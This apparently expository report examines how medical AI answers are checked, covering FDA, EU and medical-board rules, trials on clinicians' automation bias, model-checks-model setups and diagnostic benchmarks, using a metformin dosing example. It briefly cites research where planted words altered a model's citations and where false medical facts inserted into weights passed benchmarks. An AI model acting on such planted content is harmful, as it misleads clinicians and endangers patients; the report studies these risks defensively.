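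Unlike self-criticism, the fact check shows a doctor the guideline passage behind each claim, though a model chooses the passage. GPT-4o ranked the right passage first 75% of the time and in its top three 92% of the time. The system also checks answers against the same guidelines it used to write them, so a claim from an outdated guideline would pass.

### Keeping a record of sources and versions

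Alu and Oluwadare propose a record that investigators could use after something goes wrong. Every document in their system would have an author, a date, a version and a grade for the strength of its evidence. A log would record the clinician's question, the documents retrieved, the answer and any change to the collection. The log would be tamper-evident, so nobody could alter an entry without detection.

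With such a log, a hospital could establish that the system retrieved the March version of the metformin page, that the new limit arrived in April, and that the patient received the old dose in May. It could then look for other patients who received answers based on the same page. The log would provide much of the traceability that a handbook has and model weights lack.

The researchers have proposed this design but haven't built a prototype. They write that the model would reason only over the retrieved sources and that the design would ensure every claim had support. Current language models can't guarantee either. Khan and Bhuyan's model was also told to use only the passages provided, yet four planted words were enough to change its citations. A log can prove that a page was in the prompt, but the answer may still have come from the weights.

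### Correct citations and a wrong dose

Suppose a system retrieves the UK product information for metformin and a small woman's laboratory report, which gives her eGFR as 47. The model accurately cites the report for her eGFR [1] and the product information for the maximum dose at an eGFR of 45 to 59, which is 2000 mg a day [2]. It concludes that she can take up to 2000 mg a day.

But the laboratory scaled its figure to a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres, and hers is 1.4. Her kidneys actually filter

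47 × 1.4 / 1.73 = 38 mL/min

so her maximum is 1000 mg. This is the mistake that Dworakowska and colleagues warn about. A check of each claim would probably pass both cited statements, and the log would accurately record a sound search that led to twice the permitted dose.

Ashoo divides checking an AI answer into three tasks: determining whether the sources exist and contain the claims, whether the model interpreted them correctly, and whether the conclusion follows and suits the patient. Following a link completes only the first task. A physician may have to work through the evidence independently to complete the third, and Ashoo asks how much work the AI has then saved. He also notes that there is little direct evidence on how often physicians catch a wrong conclusion when every citation is accurate. In the metformin case, the pharmacist would have to notice that the answer does not mention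 the woman's body size.

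## Clinicians as checkers in rules and in trials

Rules for medical AI mostly rely on clinicians to notice its mistakes. In the United States, some software is not regulated as a medical device if a professional can review the basis for its advice. The EU will require human oversight of high-risk systems, and American medical boards hold the doctor responsible for any harm. In experiments, however, clinicians have often accepted wrong answers from AI, even after taking a course on how to evaluate it.

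### The American test

In 2016, Congress changed the legal definition of a medical device to leave out some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exemption:

1. The software doesn't process medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
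3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and leaves the decision to the professional.
4. Its developer intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software.

A company can still sell software that fails a condition, but the FDA can then regulate it as a device, and the company may need clearance or approval before selling it.

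The fourth condition is the difficult one for a language model. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software produces its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should show which patient details were used and identify any missing information. Sources should be identifiable, for example as a guideline with its date or version. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary, but they aren't binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

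The guidance doesn't mention language models, so applying it to a model that answers from its weights takes some interpretation. A hospital tool could answer the metformin question by showing the patient's eGFR next to the current drug label. This resembles an example the FDA accepts, in which software gives recommendations on a prescription drug that match the drug's current label. If the tool only replies "1000 mg a day", the developer can still explain how training works and report the model's accuracy, but can't identify the text behind the dose.

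One of the FDA's examples of software that fails the fourth condition suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails partly because the doctor can't see which variables influenced the recommendation. Another example ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, but the doctor can't open the full reports or see which studies best match the patient. A model that shows neither its sources nor the variables that influenced its answer would probably fail too.

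"Basis" could mean either the evidence that supports a dose or the process that produced it. If it means the evidence, a citation might be enough to pass, because the cited label gives the pharmacist something to review even if the model never used it. But the FDA also says it helps if professionals can understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. The experiments with planted hints showed that a model's own explanation is an unreliable guide to that.

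The FDA issued the latest version of the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency didn't ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes this large. Under one of the changes, the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. That could matter for dosing tools, because a question about a maximum dose normally has one right answer.

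The FDA also moved its restriction on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, but it still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the software didn't mention it.

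The law depends on what the developer intends, not on what doctors do, and the FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". A product can therefore stay outside device regulation without any evidence that doctors catch its mistakes.

### European duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI-enabled medical devices, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks. They must cover its ability to explain its output only "where applicable" and details of its training data only "when appropriate",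 so a developer could probably comply without being able to trace any answer to its source.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The developer must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this duty will be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on developers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people use the system.

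Article 14 has an extra rule for identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, that doesn't apply to drug doses. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

None of these duties apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, or AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The start date for AI in medical devices is now 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

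Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of EU device law. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the revision would mean that the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to them directly.

### The doctor who answers for the advice

American state medical boards license and discipline doctors but can't regulate software. In April 2024, their national federation, the FSMB, adopted a policy titled *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under this policy, the physician is ultimately responsible for using AI and should be accountable for any harm.

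Doctors who follow AI advice should be able to give a rationale. Without one, their care may fall below the accepted standard even if the patient does well. Doctors who depart from the advice should document why. The FSMB doesn't want boards to ban "black box" systems outright, because patients may benefit from them. But it expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the system reached its output, and to explain why following or ignoring it meets the standard of care.

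A doctor can meet the second expectation by checking the dose against the metformin label. The first is much harder to meet, because even Lindsey and colleagues, with full access to Claude's activations, could satisfactorily explain only a minority of its answers.

State medical boards seem to agree that responsibility stays with doctors. The Oregon Medical Board's *Artificial Augmented Intelligence* says the board will keep holding doctors responsible for the care they provide, including care that involves AI.

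Some systems may have no doctor checking their output. Utah is going ahead with a pilot of AI-enabled prescription renewals, although the state's medical licensing board called for its suspension. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), from 11 organisations, urges state boards to oppose such systems until someone has reviewed their safety and legality. The federation had already set up a working group in May to draft recommendations on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision, according to its *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation* (2026).

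### How many errors clinicians catch

In a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, junior clinicians tried to find hallucinations in medical information that GPT-4o had written for simulated encounters. According to Ashoo, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, so a hospital can't assume that doctors will catch more errors when the errors are dangerous. Ashoo cautions that the results may not apply to experienced doctors.

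Suppose a model gives 100 dosing answers, 5 of which are wrong, and a clinician with this detection rate reads them all:

errors caught = 5 × 0.158 = 0.8

errors left = 5 − 0.8 = 4.2

The review lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.2%. The clinician would have to catch more than 80% of the errors to leave fewer than one on average.

This calculation also assumes that the clinician never changes a correct answer. If they wrongly change even one of the other 95, the review adds more errors than it removes. Doctors do make this kind of mistake. Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians, says it is well documented that people tend to override algorithmic advice even after being told it is more accurate than people, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.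 A study of checking should therefore report both how many errors the clinicians caught and how many correct answers they rejected.

### Planted errors in a randomised trial

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases, so they knew what those physicians should have noticed.

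*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these cases. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and cited as evidence an electrical muscle test that wasn't in the case. A physician could have caught that part of the error just by rereading the case.

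Accounts of the trial give two different pairs of results because the researchers measured two things. Three assessors, who didn't know which group a physician was in, scored each physician's reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The researchers also recorded how often the physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct.

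| Measure | Accurate advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 | −19.7 to −8.3 |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 | −26.6 to −10.0 |

These averages probably understate the effect of wrong advice, because the second group received accurate advice in three of its six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the 14.4-point gap in first-choice diagnoses comes entirely from the other three, where it would be twice as large, or about 29 points. Physicians would then have been right in roughly 62% of the cases with flawed advice, compared with 90% when the advice was accurate.

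Consulting the AI was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so. Participants who didn't read the flawed advice couldn't be misled by it, so its effect on those who did may have been even larger.

On the other hand, 62% is much better than a detection rate of 15.8%, though the tasks were different. The junior clinicians had to find the false statements, while the physicians in Pakistan only had to reach the right diagnosis, which they might do from their own knowledge without identifying every false statement in the advice.

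Everyone in the trial took the AI training, so the trial can't support Ashoo's claim that the training made no difference. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The planted errors affected half of the cases, far more than a good current model would get wrong. Physicians who see an error only once a month may be less alert than those who see three in 75 minutes.

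### Explanations as a safeguard

An earlier experiment tested whether showing clinicians what a model had based its predictions on would help them reject its mistakes. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to Bihorac, the biased predictions reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working unaided. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on restored little of the lost accuracy.

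This AI classified images rather than writing text, but the result matters for inspection in general. Even if researchers could reliably trace a model's recommended dose to a "kidney disease" feature and a partly memorised rule, a clinician would still have to recognise that the rule was wrong. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies of mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to incorrect decisions.

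Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations from an AI significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, but correct explanations didn't significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Experienced doctors may be better at recognising a bad explanation, but the trial didn't include any.

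### Judging the case first

A common recommendation is that doctors should form their own view before they see the AI's. Bihorac reports that Brode recommends this in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and wants developers to design their software to give doctors the chance to do so. This seems sensible because a doctor who has already written down a diagnosis, such as myasthenia gravis, can compare it with the AI's suggestion.

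The trials she describes give it only limited support. Schlicker and colleagues had 48 physicians listen to recorded heart sounds while an AI became gradually less reliable. Recording their own judgment first didn't improve the physicians' overall accuracy. In a trial by Everett and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft, 70 physicians worked through written cases. Their reasoning scores averaged 82% when they gave the first opinion and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance.

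Everett and colleagues also found that the AI repeated the doctor's diagnoses more often when it had seen them. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen the doctor's list, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. A doctor who includes a diagnosis when asking for a second opinion may therefore get much the same opinion back. The pharmacist should work out the metformin dose before asking the AI but leave it out of the question.

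The most encouraging experiment tested AI tutors. Fan and colleagues randomised 496 fourth-year medical students in China and analysed results from 389. One tutor gave answers on request, while the other gave no answers and asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after losing access to the tools, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case. Of those who had started with the reasoning tutor alone, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those given no AI.

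The experiment tested students on only one case, and more than a fifth of them were missing from the analysis. It also didn't ask anyone to find an error in an AI's answer. Still, a doctor who can diagnose a case independently is more likely to recognise a wrong suggestion. AI that asks questions may preserve this ability better than AI that supplies answers.

### What doctors say they do

Between March and June 2026, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany (*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, 2026). Eight used AI every day and seven several times a week. They mostly asked for possible diagnoses, but they also often asked about medication, including doses. Most used free apps on their own devices. The American and European rules depend heavily on a product's intended purpose, so they fit poorly when a doctor opens a general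 chatbot on a phone.

The trainees most often checked an answer by comparing it with guidelines and other established references. They also opened the sources that the AI gave, asked it further questions, and judged whether the answer seemed plausible. One trainee said that to notice an error this last way, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge." A doctor who asks about a dose because they don't know it can't rely on that knowledge. Asking the same model to confirm its answer doesn't help much either, since the confirmation comes from the same weights.

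Nine of the 17 used AI to check a view they had already formed, partly because a general practice often has no senior doctor to ask. This reverses the arrangement the rules assume, in which the doctor checks the model. Fourteen said the decision remained theirs, but three admitted that an AI had strongly influenced them.

Dreher and colleagues contacted 48 trainees, and those who chose to take part may have been unusually interested in AI. The interviews also can't show how often the doctors really opened a guideline, and a survey on the same question would have a similar problem. Logs of what doctors look up after an AI answer would be better evidence.

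In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI giving wrong answers confidently. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes can usually be detected from signs such as a missing examination or uncertainty in their voice. A language model can give a wrong dose without any such sign of error.

### A second reader

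If one clinician catches so few errors, a hospital could add another. Suppose two clinicians independently read the same 100 answers, and each catches 15.8% of the 5 errors. Each error has a 0.842 chance of getting past either reader, so the number left is

5 × 0.842 × 0.842 = 3.5

It would take ten such readers to bring the expected number below one, which no hospital could afford for routine questions.

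Real readers also tend to miss the same errors. Suppose one of the five is a tenfold overdose that each reader notices 79% of the time, and the other four are outdated rules that every reader learned at medical school and nobody questions. The average detection rate is still 15.8%, but two readers would miss an average of 4.04 errors, and a hundred would still miss the four outdated rules. A single pharmacist who checks the current label could catch all five.

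A second reader should therefore work out the dose from the patient's record and the label before seeing the first reader's conclusion or the model's. This takes longer than reading an answer and agreeing with it. A hospital could reserve it for drugs whose useful dose is close to a harmful one, since the junior clinicians in the September study were no better at catching the errors that mattered most.

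### Expert panels before release

A handbook's committee can check the metformin entry once, and every reader then sees the same entry. A panel of experts can't do this for a language model, because the model writes a new answer each time, sometimes with a different dose.

A panel can only read a sample. Suppose it reads 300 answers and finds no dangerous errors. If 1% of the model's answers were dangerous, the chance of a sample with none would be

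0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05

so the panel can be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1%, provided that it recognises every dangerous error and the sample resembles real use. If it recognises only half of them, the same result is compatible with a rate of 2%.

Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review published in November 2026, cites a study in which evaluators agreed only moderately on the type and riskiness of hallucinations. It is often hard to tell whether an answer is wrong, incomplete, or correct for a different patient.

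A second round of review helps. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes how researchers prepared test items for an automatic hallucination checker. A team of 80 people had flagged more than 150 prompts, and a physician removed the ambiguous or weakly labelled ones, leaving 131. For examples of good answers, the researchers used ones that physicians had already vetted, but still had another physician check them for remaining errors.

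A hospital could instead have its panel approve a fixed set of dosing answers and let the software choose among them. The doses would then be as easy to check as those in a handbook, but the software could still choose the wrong answer for a patient. It also couldn't answer questions the panel hadn't anticipated, and the ability to do so is much of the appeal of a language model.

### A second model

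Developers often have one model check another because models process text faster than people and don't get tired. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested this with OpenManus, a system in which a language model works through a case in several steps. The researchers counted two main kinds of hallucination in simulated cases, made-up patient statements and made-up measurements, and used Llama 4 to block them. They also tried two modified versions of the system.

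| System | Hallucinations | Blocked | Left | Cases with an affected diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | 728 | 532 (73%) | 196 | 149 (69.6%) |
| OpenManus_MedAssist | 512 | 399 (78%) | 113 | 93 (43.5%) |
| OpenManus_MedAssist_Tool | 461 | 367 (80%) | 94 | 77 (36.0%) |

Llama 4 caught a much larger share of the errors than the junior clinicians did, but even in the best system the remaining errors affected more than a third of the diagnoses. The modified versions improved mainly by making fewer errors rather than by blocking a larger share of them.

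These hallucinations should also be fairly easy to check. If a system reports that a patient has a fever, a second model can look for the temperature in the case. But the case doesn't contain the correct dose of a drug, so to catch a wrong dose from the system's weights, the second model must have the right one in its own weights or look it up.

A checking model that relies on its own weights may share the first model's mistakes. Developers train different models on much of the same public text, so both models could learn an outdated metformin rule that appears on thousands of pages. Suppose the first model makes 5 errors, and 3 of them are outdated rules that the checker has also learned. If the checker misses those 3 and catches 80% of the other 2, 3.4 errors remain on average, compared with 1 if it caught 80% of all 5. Agreement between the two models would also make the outdated answers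 look more trustworthy than they are.

Using a model from another company may reduce this problem, but it won't remove errors that come from the public text. It is safer to give the checker the current label to compare the dose against. The checker may still miss errors, as Vladika and colleagues' fact check did, but it will have the right information.

A model checker can also split the checking into separate tasks. The hallucination checker in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* has seven parts, including one for citations, one for details that an answer omits or distorts, and one for unsafe recommendations and incorrect doses. A pharmacist could go straight to a flagged dose instead of rereading the whole answer. But if all the parts run on the same model, they may share its outdated knowledge.

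### What clinicians should keep

Parsons and Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argued in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026 that doctors should keep the responsibility for deciding what to do. They were responding to some people's doubts about whether doctors should check AI at all, now that it matches or outscores physicians on many diagnostic tests. UVA Research News summarises their argument in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

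Parsons and Rodman distinguish identifying a disease from managing a patient's care. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and real patients often differ from those in the trials behind a guideline. A doctor may have good reason to depart from the technically correct answer, and someone has to be accountable for that choice. Parsons and Rodman think a clinician who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

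The argument doesn't require doctors to be good at finding a model's factual errors. Even if the model were more accurate, doctors would still need to discuss doses with patients. For example, a patient with an eGFR of 38 may be allowed 1000 mg of metformin a day but struggle with the side effects, and a doctor who knows this can agree on a lower dose with them.

However, holding a doctor accountable does little to protect a patient if the doctor has no practical way to notice a wrong dose. Parsons and Rodman write that ownership "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". For a pharmacist, this means having enough time to read the label, check the patient's kidney function and work out the dose before approving it.

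## Testing results instead of inspecting the model

Doctors have prescribed metformin since the 1950s, and researchers still disagree about exactly how it lowers blood sugar. That disagreement doesn't stop doctors from prescribing it, because trials have shown that it works. A hospital could similarly test whether a language model's answers are right without trying to read its weights.

### The argument from drugs

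The philosopher Alex London argues for testing results instead of inspecting the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors used aspirin to treat pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation. London thinks this is reasonable because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, which makes an explanation of why a treatment should work less reliable than a good trial of whether it does.

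For example, in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, more patients died on the drugs encainide and flecainide than on placebo. Many doctors had expected the drugs to save lives because they suppress extra heartbeats, which are a sign of a higher risk of death after a heart attack.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, argue that a doctor can justifiably believe an algorithm's output if the process that produces it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of this reliability includes tests against known answers, robustness checks, the system's track record and expert judgment. They add that a reliable output doesn't settle what the doctor should do for the patient.

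In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that explanations of single decisions can mislead doctors. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which areas influenced a model's prediction but not which features in those areas mattered, and doctors tend to assume they were the features they would have looked for themselves. They think thorough validation, including on data from other hospitals, protects patients better than these explanations do. The trial in which highlighted X-rays barely helped clinicians reject biased predictions supports their view.

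### Two arguments for looking inside

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) agrees that explanations of black boxes are unreliable, but she recommends replacing the black boxes with models that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a points score. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. She argues that readable models are often just as accurate for data in meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure.

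Free text isn't that kind of data, and no short list of rules can cover everything a doctor might type. Steerling-8B has named concepts, but only its last step is readable. But Rudin's argument does apply to many dosing questions. The UK table for metformin is a readable model with a few rows, and a hospital has little reason to rely on a model with billions of weights when the answer is in the table.

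*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors limited to sending prompts and reading replies will find a failure only if they happen to ask the right question. With access to the weights, they can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a bad answer, or fine-tune the model to bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts don't trigger. Missed failures are a realistic worry, because models with false medical facts inserted into their weights have passed standard benchmarks.

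These positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Ghassemi and colleagues object to explaining individual answers to individual doctors, but they accept that explanation methods can help developers understand a model's general behaviour. Casper and colleagues want specialists to have access to the model, which wouldn't require pharmacists to read about its activations. Auditing a model's internals also depends on testing, because someone has to check whether a suspicious prompt produces a wrong answer.

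### How far the comparison with drugs goes

A drug trial tests one substance for a stated use. London's argument relies on this, and he wants regulators to limit each AI system to the specific tasks it has been validated for. A tool that gives maximum doses for 200 named drugs could meet that condition, but a general chatbot on a trainee's phone could not. A doctor who asks the chatbot an untested question is doing something closer to off-label prescribing, using a drug for a purpose its regulator hasn't approved.

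A developer can also replace the model behind a chat window overnight, whereas a drug manufacturer can't quietly change the molecule in a tablet. A hospital can avoid an unnoticed replacement by running an open-weight model on its own computers and comparing hashes to confirm that the model in use is the one it tested.

Results from testing a model may not carry over to new cases as well as results from a clinical trial. Human bodies are similar enough that a trial of a few thousand patients helps predict how the next patient will respond. But a model may use its weights differently to answer two questions that look alike to a doctor. For example, it can give the right metformin dose for an eGFR of 38 but fail when asked which eGFR range calls for that dose.

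Testing a model is much cheaper and safer than testing a drug. A developer can ask it 100,000 questions overnight without putting a patient at risk.

### A simulated patient

*Science* published the best-known recent test, a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, on 22 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), medical AI has typically received all of a patient's symptoms and results at once. MAI-DxO instead chooses what to ask, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results come in.

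*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the setup in detail. The researchers used 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order specific tests or end the case by committing to a diagnosis.

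A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a suitable request. At first it replied "Not Available" when the published case didn't include a test, but this revealed that the test wouldn't lead to the diagnosis. The researchers then had it invent a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

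Another model graded the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. Scores of 4 or 5 counted as correct, on the reasoning that treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. MAI-DxO is one language model playing five roles, including one that ranks the possible diagnoses and one that argues against the leading diagnosis.

In the 2026 results, MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

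These large differences are strong evidence that the system can find a diagnosis from a written case. However, the physicians worked alone, without the specialist colleagues they could consult in ordinary practice, which put them at a disadvantage. Some published cases may also have been in the training text. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases apart partly to check for this, but cases that were new in 2025 may be in the training text of later models.

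The test covers diagnosis, so a high score doesn't show that the system would choose the right dose. Each of the journal's cases also involves a notable illness. In a real clinic many patients have nothing serious, and a system that keeps looking for one could expose them to unnecessary tests. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare MAI-DxO's assessments with those of physicians. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft has not given a start date.

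### Four emergencies

A test of ChatGPT Health, the consumer health service OpenAI launched in January 2026, had much more worrying results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and the service had to judge how urgently the patient needed care. Three physicians independently set the correct urgency level for each case. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the service under-triaged 52% of true emergencies, meaning it recommended care that was not urgent enough, and recommended overly urgent care for 65% of non-urgent cases.

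The exact under-triage rate is 51.6%, or 33 of 64 responses, and those responses came from only four cases. If two cases failed in all 16 versions, they would account for 32 of the 33 failures. The result is good evidence that the product mishandled particular emergencies, which is serious, but a poor estimate of how often it would mishandle emergencies in general.

The prompt was also unusual because it required a letter from A to D and told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested whether this affected accuracy. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they tested five other models, on 17 cases they wrote themselves. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% when the models answered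 messages written as a patient might write them.

On one asthma emergency, changing only the form of the answer had a dramatic effect:

| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

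A bad test may be only part of the reason the models looked dangerous. The revised version of the paper has a more cautious title, which presents the format as one influence among others ("not only model capability"). Free text also produced the worst result on the four original emergencies. Six models under-triaged 50% of the time in free text, compared with 21% when they had to answer with a letter and 17% with the exact original prompt.

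Part of the difficulty is in grading free text. A model may advise someone to go to hospital only if their blood pressure is above a certain level, and that advice may not match any single multiple-choice option. In their work on model internals, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that whether multiple choice raises or lowers a score depends on the model. A hospital therefore can't correct a published score for format by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. It would have to test the product in the form its patients will use.

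### From a finished record to a conversation

Many tests give the model a record that a clinician has already organized. In another *Science* study, from April 2026, an OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of emergency room cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model worked from text alone, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) points out, while a doctor also has to consider images, sounds and a patient's manner.

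In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) add that the model was not significantly better than the physicians at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. Several of these critics work for the company Atman Labs, but the point matters for safety. It is also consistent with a separate study in *JAMA Network Open*, which found models better at naming a final diagnosis than at listing the possibilities, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

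Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, directly compared how models perform with finished records and with conversations. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, assigned each case one of five urgency levels. The researchers scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and larger mistakes lower the score more. With finished records, the models scored 0.59 to 0.70.

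The models then received conversations between a nurse and a patient a few turns at a time, and could either commit to a level or wait for more. On 50 conversations, the best model scored 0.295 and three experienced clinicians scored 0.887 to 0.943. Most models committed early, while the clinicians tended to wait. Deleting later parts of the conversation hardly affected the models' scores, so the models seem to have chosen a level based on the patient's opening complaint. When asked separately, Claude and GPT could identify the warning signs in those later parts.

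Language models wrote these 50 conversations from hospital records, and real patients may talk differently. The main comparison tested models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, although switching it on didn't help most of them. MAI-DxO, which has a role for challenging the first guess, might do better, but the study didn't include it.

Models can also perform worse when people use them than when they are tested alone. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a randomised study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. Three older models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the written scenarios directly. People using the same models identified one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group without the models.

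### Trials with patients

There is very little evidence on whether patients do better when language models are used in their care, which is what drug regulators would want to know. A review cited by Sivanathan and colleagues found 4,609 studies of language models in medicine up to late 2025, of which only 19 were randomised trials that followed real care as it happened.

One of the largest studies in live care, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an OpenAI-based tool that warned them about possible mistakes, and others didn't. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

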